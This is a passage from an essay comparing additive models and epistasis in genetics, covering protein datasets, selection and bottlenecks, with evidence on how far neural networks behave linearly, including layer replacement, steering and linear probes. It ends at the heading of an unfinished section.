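With pairs of amino acids and the curve included, the model explained at least 92% of the variance in every dataset. Its predictions were off by more than a fifth of the measured range for at most 2% of the sequences in any dataset. The curve helped most where many sequences lay at the limits of measurement. In one experiment on the antibody CR9114, 99.9% of the 65,536 sequences showed no measurable binding to an influenza B strain, and the curve raised the share of variance explained by single amino acids from 1% to 97%. Nearly all the variance in that dataset came from the about 65 sequences that did bind, so the 97% mostly reflects how well the model distinguished them from the rest.

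Park and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated epistasis by starting from a single reference. When they calculated effects exactly from the original protein, the median share of variance explained in more heavily mutated sequences was below 20%, even with terms for interactions among three mutations. They also give an example with the same values as the pigment table, in which an additive model explains 0%, 33% or 67% of the variance depending on the reference. These percentages are squared correlations, which ignore errors in the overall level and spread of the predictions. The three models' actual errors are equally large, since each model is wrong about one genotype by one unit.

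In a reply to an early version of the paper, Dupic and colleagues, whose group had produced several of the datasets, wrote that most of the original studies had fitted their models by least squares instead of using this method. For loci with two alleles, a least-squares fit makes the same predictions whether the terms are measured from a reference or from the mean. For example, the best additive fit to the pigment table with equally common alleles is −0.25 + 0.5x + 0.5y, even with ab as the reference.

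In a published response, *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) accept that the predictions match but deny that this makes the descriptions equivalent. The coefficient of 0.5 is the average effect of A, but A has no effect in an ab plant. A biochemist would be wrong to read the fitted coefficient as the effect of a mutation in the reference protein. Both groups have a good point, because the argument about equivalence concerns predictions and the reply concerns what the terms mean.

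### Can large interactions explain little variance?

The two groups also disagree about interactions among many sites. Dupic and colleagues hold that these can be widespread and significant without adding much to the variance explained. Park and colleagues call this claim self-contradictory and attribute the apparent interactions to measurement error, which accumulates because estimating an interaction among k sites combines 2ᵏ measurements.

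An interaction can be larger than a single mutation's effect yet contribute less variance. When both alleles at each locus are equally common, an averaged interaction of size E among k loci contributes E²/4ᵏ to the variance. Poelwijk and colleagues give data on four mutations in a potassium channel, where the four-way interaction is 19.1 and the largest average effect of a single mutation is 3.5. The interaction is more than five times as large but contributes less than half as much variance. In their 16 measurements, single effects together account for 52% of the variance, pairs for 24%, triples for 5% and the four-way interaction for 19%.

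Noise is a serious problem when researchers fit every possible term, but less so when they stop at a lower order. Dupic and colleagues found that a model with interactions among up to five sites best predicted the binding of CR9114 to an H1 influenza strain. Some of its five-way terms reached 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005. The antibody varied at 16 sites, so each of these terms averages over the 2,048 combinations of the other 11. Measurement error therefore probably doesn't explain the largest terms. But with alleles coded as −1 and +1, a term of 0.5 becomes 0.016, which is how far that interaction alone shifts the predicted binding of any one sequence up or down. Even a real interaction of that size barely changes a prediction, although many of them together could matter.

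Whether those interactions are specific to particular sites depends on the curve. Dupic and colleagues simulated a trait with additive effects at 12 loci, just four pairwise interactions and no global curve. When they plotted the trait against an additive model's predictions, the points followed a bend that a researcher could easily mistake for a limit of measurement. In their antibody data, clusters of very weak or very strong binders often shared particular mutations, so they thought fitting a curve would hide real interactions. They also argued that binding energies should need no curve, since independent effects on energy already add up.

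Park and colleagues answer that these energies can still be distorted, because laboratories calculate them from assays with a limited range. Adding the curve substantially improved the fit in 17 of the 20 datasets. Their own simulation had interactions modelled on a real protein and no global curve, and the fitted curve absorbed none of the interactions. The two simulations are compatible, because whether a curve absorbs interactions depends on their pattern. Dupic and colleagues suggest measuring the assay's response directly where possible, which would show how much of the bend comes from the assay.

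Their objection to the averages themselves is harder to answer. Dupic and colleagues consider the name "reference-free" misleading because the effects change when researchers add a site to the experiment or hold one constant. For example, the average effect of A in the pigment table rises from 0.5 to 1 if every plant has B. The 20 datasets are good evidence that single and pairwise terms can predict a protein's behaviour across a chosen set of sequences, but the effect those terms assign to an amino acid can change in a different set.

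Natural variation also shows how weak interactions can add up. *Deciphering polymorphism in 61,157 Escherichia coli genomes via epistatic sequence landscapes* examined genes with exactly two amino-acid changes from a reference strain. A model trained to predict the effects of mutations gave each pair of changes about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. Yet models that included interactions were better at predicting which amino acids occur in *E. coli* than models that treated sites independently. Many small interactions with the rest of the protein probably together determine a mutation's effect, even though hardly any single pair interacts strongly.

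### A neural network that learned to add

If the effects of mutations on proteins are often close to additive, a model can predict their combined effects well without learning any interactions. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* (2026), a method for designing improved proteins, trains a neural network on proteins with one or two mutations and uses it to choose combinations of five or more. Its developers credited the network's success to learning epistasis from the double mutants, but did not compare the network with an additive model.

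*Additive baselines furnish no evidence for epistasis learning by MULTI-evolve* (Visani, Verma and DeWitt, April 2026) fitted an additive model to the network's training data and found that the two models' predictions were almost perfectly correlated for all three engineered proteins. DeWitt Lab's *Additivity is all you need?* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.999 for variants of the enzyme APEX with five to nine mutations. The network was no better than the additive model on test data and did not reproduce the interactions in its own training data. The successful designs therefore amounted to combining the mutations with the best individual effects, which protein engineers have done for decades.

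The developers had also reported that the network's predictions improved when they added double mutants to a training set of single mutants, and improved again when they added triple mutants. They took this as evidence that the network was learning interactions, but Visani and colleagues found the same improvement when they fitted an additive model to the same benchmark data. Each addition made the training set larger, which helps any model estimate the effects of single mutations.

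These results are strong evidence about what the network learned, but not about how the proteins work. Leonie Brüne's 2026 commentary on the reanalysis goes further than the evidence in describing the method as unable to learn epistasis. DeWitt Lab limits its conclusion to MULTI-evolve as trained and notes that machine-learning models can learn interactions in principle. They may need a great deal of data. In simulations in Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025), deep learning outperformed linear models only when the number of samples was at least 20% of the number of possible interactions. For a trait with 1,000 loci, that would be about 100,000 samples, counting only pairwise interactions.

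A reviewer for Arcadia Science also pointed out that the MULTI-evolve experiments measured each combination of mutations only once. If a double mutant's measured value differs from the sum of its single effects, the cause could be an interaction or an error in one measurement. The additive model can show that the network found no useful interactions, but it would take repeated measurements to find out whether the data contained any.

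## When does an additive summary give wrong predictions?

An allele's average effect is specific to one population, and it can change even when the genes still work the same way. How much this matters depends on whether a researcher wants to predict traits in the same population, in a different one, or in a single individual after a genetic change.

### How an average effect changes

Suppose an output f depends on two inputs that are each either on (1) or off (0), such as two alleles or two features of a prompt:

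f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂.

If the inputs are independent and the second is on with frequency E[x₂], the average effect has the same form as in the conversion from a reference genotype to a population:

average effect of x₁ = b₁ + b₁₂E[x₂].

If the frequency with which the second input, x₂, is on changes by Δ, the average effect of x₁ changes by b₁₂Δ, even though x₁ itself has not changed. The effect can reverse if b₁ and b₁₂ have opposite signs. For an exclusive-or, b₁ is 1 and b₁₂ is −2, so the average effect of x₁ is 0.8 when x₂ is on in 10% of cases and −0.8 when it is on in 90%.

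Barton and Turelli, in *Effects of genetic drift on variance components under a general model*, extend this calculation to any number of loci. With three loci, the average effect of the first changes by

b₁₂Δ₂ + b₁₃Δ₃ + b₁₂₃Δ₂Δ₃,

where the interaction terms are those of the original population. The three-way interaction matters little if both frequency changes are small, because it is multiplied by their product. Legarra, Garcia-Baccino and colleagues (2021), in *The correlation of substitution effects across populations and generations*, use an approximation of this kind. They estimate how far an allele's effects differ between two populations from the differences in allele frequency, pairwise interactions and dominance.

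The monkeyflower study, *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, applied the same reasoning to seven loci from one natural population in Oregon. The researchers bred plants that were genetically uniform except at two of the loci. They grew all nine genotypes for each of 11 pairs of loci and used about 10,500 measurements of flowering time and three flower dimensions. They then calculated V_A at 200 random sets of allele frequencies, both with the interactions and with only the effects each locus had alone.

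When the interactions were included and frequencies were drawn from a uniform distribution, the additive share was between 60% and 80% for all four traits. But each locus's average effect, and therefore its contribution to V_A, depended heavily on the frequencies at the other loci. Locus x10a had a substantial average effect on one trait, but without the interactions it would have contributed almost nothing to V_A. In another case, the interactions reversed the direction of an average effect.

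Interactions raised the average V_A for the length of the pistil (the female part of the flower) from 0.08 to 0.14, and lowered it for flower width from 0.29 to 0.23. V_A changed most for flowering time, from 0.11 to 0.62, but that estimate is less reliable because the estimated V_G without interactions was 0.01, which is impossible if V_A is 0.11. The allele frequencies were also simulated, so the study shows how much average effects could vary, not how much they differ between actual populations.

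### Selection over many generations

Selection changes allele frequencies, so it can change the average effects that a breeder relies on. The earlier calculation, in which V_A predicted ten generations of progress almost perfectly, assumed constant variances. Hansen argues that this assumption led geneticists to dismiss epistasis too quickly. He accepts that the gains from epistatic variance fade once selection stops, but changes in V_A have permanent consequences. When an allele becomes more common, it changes the effects of the alleles it interacts with. Selection then changes the frequencies of those alleles, which changes the effect of the first allele.

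The outcome depends on whether the interactions have a consistent direction. Alleles that raise the trait tend to strengthen one another's effects in *positive directional epistasis* and weaken them in *negative directional epistasis*. Carter, Hermisson and Hansen (2005) simulated selection for a higher trait value in *The role of epistatic gene interactions in the response to selection*, using populations of 1,000 individuals with 20 loci and the same initial V_A. When the interactions were random in direction, the response was essentially the same as with no interactions, and in simulations with weaker epistasis this lasted for hundreds of generations. Positive epistasis rapidly increased V_A and led to a much higher final trait value, while negative epistasis rapidly reduced V_A and led to a lower final value.

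In their equations, the main effect of interactions on V_A in one generation is

change in V_A ≈ 2βεV_A²,

where β is the strength of selection and ε is the average interaction between loci, with its sign. Random interactions cancel in ε. If ε is 1 when we measure the trait in units of its mean, selection that would otherwise raise the mean by 1% in a generation raises it by 1.005%, which would be very hard to detect. But V_A grows by about 2% in the same generation. If ε stayed constant and nothing else affected V_A, it would double by the time the trait had risen by 35%.

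This can happen even when the additive share is high. The variances and interaction strengths that Carter and colleagues report imply an additive share of about 95% at the start of their main simulations with directional epistasis. Hansen makes the general point that genetic variance can remain almost entirely additive at every step while the genes' effects change greatly over the whole process.

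Interactions can also make the outcome depend on the order of events. In one of Hansen's examples, A and B each raise the trait by one unit per copy, but each pairing of an A copy with a B copy lowers it by one unit. B therefore raises the trait in aa individuals and lowers it in AA individuals, so selection for a high trait value will spread B through an all-aa population and remove it from an all-AA one.

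Barton is less concerned about epistasis because he considers random interactions among many loci. He simulated 100 individuals with 3,000 loci, in a model where interactions produced most of the additive variance. Selection moved the trait by about 11 genetic standard deviations in 100 generations, yet the additive variance ended only 25% lower than it would have been without selection. In *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection*, Paixao and Barton (2016) also assume that interactions have no overall direction. They find that when selection is much stronger than genetic drift, epistasis can increase the total response only if some initially harmful alleles become beneficial as the genetic background changes.

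Barton agrees with Hansen that systematically positive interactions would speed up the response to selection and systematically negative ones would slow it down. It is not yet clear how common such interactions are. The monkeyflower loci showed no clear trend in either direction. But Hansen cites an experiment in which breeders selected chickens for high or low body size for 42 generations. Four interacting loci produced a considerably larger response than would be expected without epistasis.

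In *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture*, Onabanjo, Meuwissen and colleagues (2026) represented gene interactions with neural networks. They trained three networks to predict feed efficiency in pigs from 12,000 loci, then used each to assign trait values during 20 generations of simulated breeding. V_A grew to about four times its initial value with the largest network, stayed nearly constant with the medium one and disappeared with the smallest. With conventional models, including those with random pairwise interactions, 55–64% of the initial V_A remained. Onabanjo and colleagues attribute the growth to epistatic variance becoming additive. However, selection may have produced allele combinations unlike any in the training data, so the growth could reflect how the largest network extrapolates rather than how pig genes interact.

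### How a bottleneck creates additive variance

A temporary reduction in population size, or *bottleneck*, can turn epistatic variance into additive variance, as Hill and colleagues showed with their formula. Barton and Turelli explain why, in an analysis that is simplest for organisms with one copy of each gene.

Let α be the average effect of an allele before the bottleneck. Afterwards it is α + b₁₂Δ, where Δ is the random change in frequency at the second locus. Increases and decreases balance, so Δ averages zero. But the average of Δ² is Fq(1 − q), where q is the original frequency at the second locus and F is again the proportion of heterozygosity lost. The expected square of the new average effect is therefore

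α² + b₁₂²Fq(1 − q).

V_A depends on this square, so it gains from random changes that cancel in the average effect itself. It also shrinks by a factor of 1 − F, because the first locus has lost heterozygosity too. Adding the contributions of both loci gives

expected new V_A = (1 − F)(V_A + 2F·V_AA).

The factor of 2 appears because the interaction contributes to the average effects of both loci. In the pigment example with both frequencies at 0.5, a bottleneck that removes a quarter of the heterozygosity reduces the expected V_A from 0.125 to 0.117. Without the interaction, V_A would have fallen to 0.094. The expected V_AA falls faster, from 0.063 to 0.035, so the additive share rises from 67% to 77%.

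These figures are averages over many possible bottlenecks. In any single bottleneck, an allele's effect may become stronger, weaker or reversed. V_A increases on average only if it starts below two-thirds of V_G. That threshold rises to about four-fifths if organisms have two copies of each gene, there is no dominance, and genes interact only in pairs.

Several experiments have found higher additive genetic variance (V_A) after a severe population bottleneck, but dominance could be responsible, since a recessive allele has a larger average effect when it is more common. *Will Population Bottlenecks and Multilocus Epistasis Increase Additive Genetic Variance?* (Turelli and Barton, 2006) concludes that epistasis is unlikely to cause large increases in V_A in biologically plausible models. In the simulations in *The Impact of Non-additive Effects on the Genetic Correlation Between Populations*,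 little epistatic variance became additive variance during 50 generations of selection, largely because the U-shaped distribution of allele frequencies meant there was little epistatic variance to convert.

Conversion matters more over the long term when drift is much stronger than selection on each allele. Paixao and Barton show that the total response of a population with one copy of each gene is then proportional to its initial V_G, whatever the mixture of additive and epistatic variance. If V_A is 80% of V_G, a forecast that treats V_A as the only genetic variance will be accurate at first but predict only 80% of the eventual response. With two copies of each gene, pairwise epistatic variance counts double, so if it makes up the other 20% of V_G, the forecast will predict only two-thirds of the response.

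### Changing one individual

Someone who removes an allele from one individual needs to know its effect in that individual's genetic background. Removing x₁ changes f by −(b₁ + b₁₂x₂), but the additive model predicts −(b₁ + b₁₂E[x₂]). With many interacting loci, these errors can together outweigh the average effect, and the trait then moves in the opposite direction from the prediction.

*Beneath the surface of the sum* illustrates this by simulating a trait such as cholesterol, with the aim of bringing every individual below the population mean. One strategy repeatedly disables the individual's variant with the largest trait-raising average effect. The other disables the pair of variants with the largest trait-raising interaction.

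When the interacting variants were all rare, the additive model captured little of the epistasis, and disabling single variants often raised the trait further. A few individuals ran out of variants to disable. Disabling pairs lowered the trait steadily in everyone. When the variants covered the full range of frequencies, the additive model captured most of the epistasis, and both strategies generally lowered the trait.

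A simple calculation shows why frequency matters. Suppose an allele has no effect alone but interacts with many others, each with frequency p, and that the interactions are randomly positive or negative. If each individual has one copy of each gene, the allele's average effect is p times the sum of its interactions, and the variance of its effect between individuals is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared interactions. An average effect of typical size is therefore √(p/(1 − p)) standard deviations from zero. At p = 0.05, this is 0.23, and removing the allele moves the trait in the direction opposite to the one its average effect predicts in about 41% of carriers. At p = 0.5, this happens in about 16%. Such errors are less common if the variant is chosen for having the largest average effect.

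The pairwise strategy in the simulation also used the true interactions, which researchers seldom know. The results are only a warning about what rare interacting variants could do, because in tests so far, the combined effects of rare variants and polygenic scores have looked additive.

An additive summary can make such errors even when the additive share is high. The share was about 90% in the exclusive-or with both inputs at a frequency of 0.05, yet one in 20 individuals with x on also has y on. Turning x off in those individuals raises the output from 0 to 1, whereas the additive fit predicts a fall of 0.9.

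### Three uses of the same model

In the pigment field where A and B both have a frequency of 0.9, the best additive fit is −0.81 + 0.9x + 0.9y, and it accounts for 95% of the variance. Its accuracy depends on the question:

| Quantity | Additive prediction | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Average pigment in the same field | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average pigment in a field with both frequencies at 0.1 | −0.63 | 0.01 |
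| Change from breaking A in a plant with B | −0.9 | −1 |
| Change from breaking A in a plant without B | −0.9 | 0 |

A model that predicts well on a random sample of plants left out of the fit will also predict well on new plants from the same field. It will still be wrong about rare combinations, but these will be just as rare among the new plants.

Even if an additive model fits one population well, the average effects may be different in another. To make predictions for a changed population, a researcher has to estimate the effects again there, or measure the interactions and correct for the new allele frequencies. The same problem can arise when a linear probe trained on one set of prompts is used on another.

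The average effect correctly predicts the mean result of an intervention across many plants. If a breeder breaks A in randomly chosen plants that carry it, the plants lose 0.9 units of pigment on average. But nine in ten lose a whole unit and the rest lose nothing, so no single plant loses 0.9 units.

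## In what sense are neural networks mostly linear?

An additive model can describe a population well and still be wrong about every individual in it. Some researchers describe neural networks as mostly linear, and that description could have a similar problem. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a 2023 blog post by beren, collected the early evidence. In image generators, moving along a straight line through the space of internal activations could give a face sunglasses or longer hair. Averaging the weights of different models produced merged models that worked. Erasing a few directions from a network's activations often removed a concept, and linear probes recovered a fair amount of information.

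Beren suggested that training finds linear functions more easily, that the usual activation functions are themselves close to linear, and that linear representations generalize better. A less encouraging possibility was that people can only recognize linear features and miss the rest. When a reader asked what was linear, beren replied that the claim was about a network's internal features, and that the map from its input to its output clearly isn't linear. Beren guessed that the features were 90% linear but called the number completely uncalibrated. Another reader thought the evidence was irrelevant and proposed checking whether f(x + y) is close to f(x) + f(y) instead.

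Later work has tested several different claims under the name of linearity:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations | A concept whose values lie on a circle or another curve |
| Components add their outputs to a common stream | Nothing, in a standard transformer, because engineers build it that way |
| A linear map fits what a layer does on typical data | Large errors on ordinary text |
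| The output responds linearly to small changes | Small changes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects |

All four can hold in a network whose inputs interact completely. Suppose that two features, x and y, are each either 0 or 1 and have separate directions in the residual stream. One neuron reads both and adds this amount to the stream:

2 × max(0, x + y − 1.5).

The result is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, as in the pigment table, so neither feature affects the result without the other. A linear fit still captures most of the variance when both features are common, and small enough changes to x or y have proportional effects, whichever of the four combinations we start from.

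### Concepts as directions

We can treat a network's activations at one point as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" would be roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do.

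The strong version has several counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which suits a sequence that repeats. Some models represent the numbers they use in addition as points on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, but that directions approximate many features well over a useful range.

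The weak version is hard to refute because a single example satisfies it. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity needs to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In two language models, researchers found a linear form for relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones such as company and chief executive. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

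Even if we knew the direction of every feature, we would not know how the network uses them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that features have a linear form and that a later layer can read them linearly. If both are true, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The next layer has far too few neurons to read each feature separately, which suggests that it does more than extract them one by one. Finding a direction for x is like finding out which allele a plant carries, in that we still have to learn what the allele does in plants with and without B.

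### The common stream

Because a transformer's components add their outputs to the residual stream, researchers can split a prediction into each component's contribution. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer, which correctly predicts that the last letter of ACETYLCHOLINE is "E". Three paths lead to the output: one directly from the current token, one through attention and one through the MLP layer. The continuations they score highest are "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", but all three paths also give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total.

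This sum is exact, but the MLP layer's output still depends on what attention has added to the stream. Larger transformers also have *normalization* steps, which rescale the stream by its overall size, so each contribution affects how much the others are scaled.

An attention head selects which positions to read from, and an MLP layer selects which neurons to activate and how strongly. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) shows that if we hold these selections at the values they had on one prompt, the rest of the network becomes a linear graph from the input to the output. The selections, and therefore the graph, differ from prompt to prompt.

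When x and y are both 1, the single neuron is active and its output is 2x + 2y − 3, which equals 1. When only one feature is present, the neuron is off and its output is 0, but the same formula gives −1.

### Replacing layers with linear maps

The closest counterpart to the additive share is how well a linear map fits a layer. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) used a linear map to predict the residual stream after each layer from the stream before it. The best linear fit captured about 99% of the variance.

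Most of that fit comes from the stream, which each layer carries forward and changes only by adding to it. Suppose a layer adds something one-tenth as large as the stream, and a linear map can't predict any of it. The map still captures 1/(1 + 0.1²) of the variance, or about 99%. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers do add relatively little, and that the fit was much worse when they subtracted the incoming stream first. They also found rare tokens with large errors.

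*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) avoided this problem by fitting only what each block adds. (A *block* is one layer's attention heads and MLP together.) In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a linear map captured about 95% of the variance in every block. In Mistral 7B, which has about 58 times as many parameters, the figure was only 17% in the first block, rising to 58% near the middle and 93% in the last block.

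Salfati then replaced blocks with their linear maps and measured *perplexity*, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing Mistral's last block raised perplexity by 1.71, from a baseline of about 11. Replacing five blocks in sequence in an unnamed model raised it by 151. By the fifth replacement, the linear fit had fallen from 0.94 to 0.60.

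The errors from each replacement stay in the stream and accumulate. They also change the inputs to later blocks, whose linear maps Salfati had fitted to the original inputs. Average effects fail in the same way when the genetic background changes. The evidence comes from only two models, one collection of Wikipedia text and 16 held-out samples, but other studies found similar problems.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced only the MLP layers, one at a time. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing one of the middle layers raised perplexity by less than 4%, but replacing the first layer raised it by 513%.

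In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing twelve of these layers would raise perplexity by at most 34%. When Balogh replaced twelve at once, perplexity rose by 246%. The two experiments used different portions of text, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the replacements must interact strongly.

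Balogh concluded that some of the nonlinear layers were harmful, because retraining GPT-2 Medium with four of these layers made linear improved its perplexity by 10.2%, and by 13.5% after more training. But ordinary retraining with every layer intact improved it by 14.8%. Only a version that could switch between the linear map and the original layer did better than ordinary retraining, with a 17.3% improvement. So most of the improvement probably came from the retraining.

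A linear map can also replace a whole run of blocks. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 2 7B by a quarter this way, and the model kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score without retraining. This is a much better result than Salfati's, perhaps partly because with a single map, there are no later maps to receive altered inputs. But a model can keep most of its benchmark accuracy while its text predictions get much worse. The same method left Llama 3 8B with 91% of its average accuracy but raised its perplexity from 3.1 to 15.9. Removing the blocks without replacing them left the model with 82.5% of its accuracy but raised its perplexity to over 2,200.

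### Typical tokens and important directions

A good average fit can also hide a few large errors. Balogh measured how much the loss on each token increased when a linear map replaced an MLP layer in the middle of GPT-2 Medium. The median increase was a negligible 0.003, but for one token in 20 it was at least 0.45, enough to reduce the probability of the correct token by more than a third.

Whether a word needed the nonlinear layer depended on its context, just as an allele's effect can depend on its genetic background. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the layer in one set of Wikipedia articles, then checked them in other articles. Of the 149 that appeared there often enough to test, fewer than a third still met the criterion.

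Variance is a poor guide to importance in another way as well. Salfati found that just eight of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream held about 95% of its variance. Restricting the stream to its highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8 had these effects:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
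| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Later layers can be very sensitive to directions in which the stream varies little. In Mistral, Salfati compared the 128 directions with the most variance with the 128 that best predicted the last block's output, and found a 4% overlap. Two random sets of 128 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%. This shows that a linear map could capture 95% of a layer's variance and still lose most of the information the next layers depend on. The experiment does not test linearity, since restricting the stream to a subset of directions is a linear operation.

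### Small changes

Any smooth function looks linear if the changes are small enough, so what matters is how large they can be before the approximation fails. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested this in GPT-2-style models with prompts ending in "The capital of Spain is". They measured how much higher the model scored "Madrid" than "London", then added two vectors to the residual stream, first separately and then together. Their measure of error was

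|joint effect − sum of separate effects| / (|first effect| + |second effect|).

The numerator is the size of the interaction term, so this is close to the check that beren's reader proposed. The error was mostly below 0.2 for small vectors and grew for larger ones. This test covered only one position in one layer. In tests that varied the size of a single vector at other positions, some responses were nearly linear and others were strongly nonlinear.

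Larger changes to the activations can have effects that are far from linear. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations that two prompts produced after the first layer and moved gradually from one to the other. The output changed fairly steadily when the prompts were similar, but when they were dissimilar it barely changed at first, then jumped and levelled off. The jumps became sharper with training and in larger models, while untrained networks responded almost linearly.

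Measuring only small changes on one of these plateaus would make the activation seem almost irrelevant. Small changes are also misleading for the single neuron. If x is 1 and y is 0, a slight increase in y does nothing, but raising y to 1 turns the neuron on. If both are 1, extrapolating from the local slope gives a drop of 2 in the output when y is removed, but the output drops by only 1. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which removing a learned feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling the feature did. In a linear system, the two effects would be equal and opposite.

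Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) give evidence more favourable to linearity in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They found that the slopes of a layer's response were strongly correlated, though not identical, at different activations, and used them to steer models away from toxic or untruthful text. This doesn't contradict the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found, because Skifstad and colleagues examined one layer at a time. A change made after the first layer passes through all the later ones, so small departures from linearity can build up. The steering method also measures the activations again at each layer and adjusts, so it doesn't need the linear prediction to be exact.

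### Exact linear maps for one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtained linear maps that reproduce a model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. The method works on models with up to 70 billion parameters. It fixes the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of each activation function at the values they take on one input. The rest is linear, much as in the graph that Chen and colleagues describe.

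These maps are exact only for the input that produced them. For example, at x = 3, we can hold one factor of x² fixed and write the function as 3x, which correctly gives 9. At x = 3.1, 3x gives 9.3, but the true value is 9.61. The formula captures only about half of the change because the fixed factor should have changed too. Golden also notes that the maps fail even for nearby inputs and must be recalculated for every sequence. They can help explain one prediction, but their accuracy is not evidence that the network is linear.

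But collections of such maps can reveal interactions. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), which Golden co-wrote, applies the method to networks trained on simulated genotypes and traits. These networks were simple enough for each map to give the true local slopes. Averaging the maps over all test genotypes recovered the additive effects, and averaging them separately for each combination of alleles at two loci recovered the epistasis.

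This works because each slope is an allele's effect in one genetic background. In the pigment example, the mean slope for A is its average effect, and the difference between A's slopes in plants with and without B is the interaction between A and B.

### Do the genetic reasons for additivity carry over?

In genetics, large additive shares can arise from extreme allele frequencies, from interactions that contribute to average effects, and from linkage disequilibrium. Each has a possible counterpart in networks. Many features resemble rare alleles because they are present in only a small share of tokens. If two features have effects of their own, rarity favours an additive fit, as it did for exclusive-or. For example, when each feature is present in 1% of cases and their interaction is as large as either effect alone, the additive share is 99.5%.

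But a network can have many rare features active at once. Suppose that there are N independent features, each present with a small probability p, so that an average of m = Np are active together. Each has an effect of size b, and a fraction s of all pairs also have an interaction of size b, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Since p is small, the interactions add little to the average effects, and

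V_A ≈ mb²

V_I ≈ sm²b²/2

additive share ≈ 2/(2 + sm).

The additive share now depends on how many features are active together:

| Features active together | Every pair interacts | One pair in 100 interacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 20 | 9% | 91% |
| 200 | 1% | 50% |

The signs of the interactions matter just as much. If 20 features are active together and every pair interacts, the additive share is 9% when the signs are random but 98% when every effect and interaction is positive. Studies that replace whole layers can't show which case is closer to a real network, because they don't measure interactions between individual features.

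Mutation and drift produce the U-shaped distribution of allele frequencies. This distribution has no obvious counterpart in neural networks, because the text determines how often most features occur. If nearly all features are usually absent, interactions between common features may be too few to outweigh those between rare ones, and a sum of AND-like interactions would then have a low additive share.

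Correlated features resemble alleles in linkage disequilibrium. If two features always occur together, no sample of ordinary text can separate their effects. Other combinations never occur, so sampling text cannot show how the network would respond to them. In the one-layer model from Transformer Circuits Thread, for example, the token "IN" has its largest direct connection to "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Other paths outweigh this connection, so it has little effect on the predictions. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01. Many connections that barely matter on the training text could matter on other inputs.

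A researcher's choice of prompts can hide or expose an interaction. If every prompt asks about a capital city, the feature for capitals has a frequency of 1. The feature for France then seems to raise the score of "Paris" by itself, even if it would do nothing in a prompt about French food. If the researcher uses all four combinations of the two features equally often, as in a cross between two inbred lines, they can calculate the interaction directly from the four average outputs. Geneticists who study humans can't create combinations this way. But prompts that combine features in unusual ways may differ greatly from the text a network normally receives, so the additive share measured on them may not apply to that text.

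## What does a successful linear probe show?

The choice of prompts matters for linear probes too, because researchers fit them with the same kind of regression that gives average effects. They run a network on labelled inputs, record the activations at one layer, and find the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the label. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes for the base forms and inflections of words, calculates the weights as

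W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Each row of X holds the activations for one word, Y holds the labels and I is the identity matrix. If λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. A larger λ keeps the weights small, so the probe fits less of the noise in the training data. For yes/no labels, many researchers use logistic regression instead.

They then test the probe on inputs they left out of the fit. *Accuracy* is the share of correct answers when scores above a chosen threshold count as "yes". The *AUROC*, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

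A high score shows that a linear model can predict the property from the activations on data like the test data. Researchers often also want to conclude that the network uses the property, or that it computed the property by adding up evidence. Either conclusion can be false even when the probe is almost always right.

### A probe for exclusive-or

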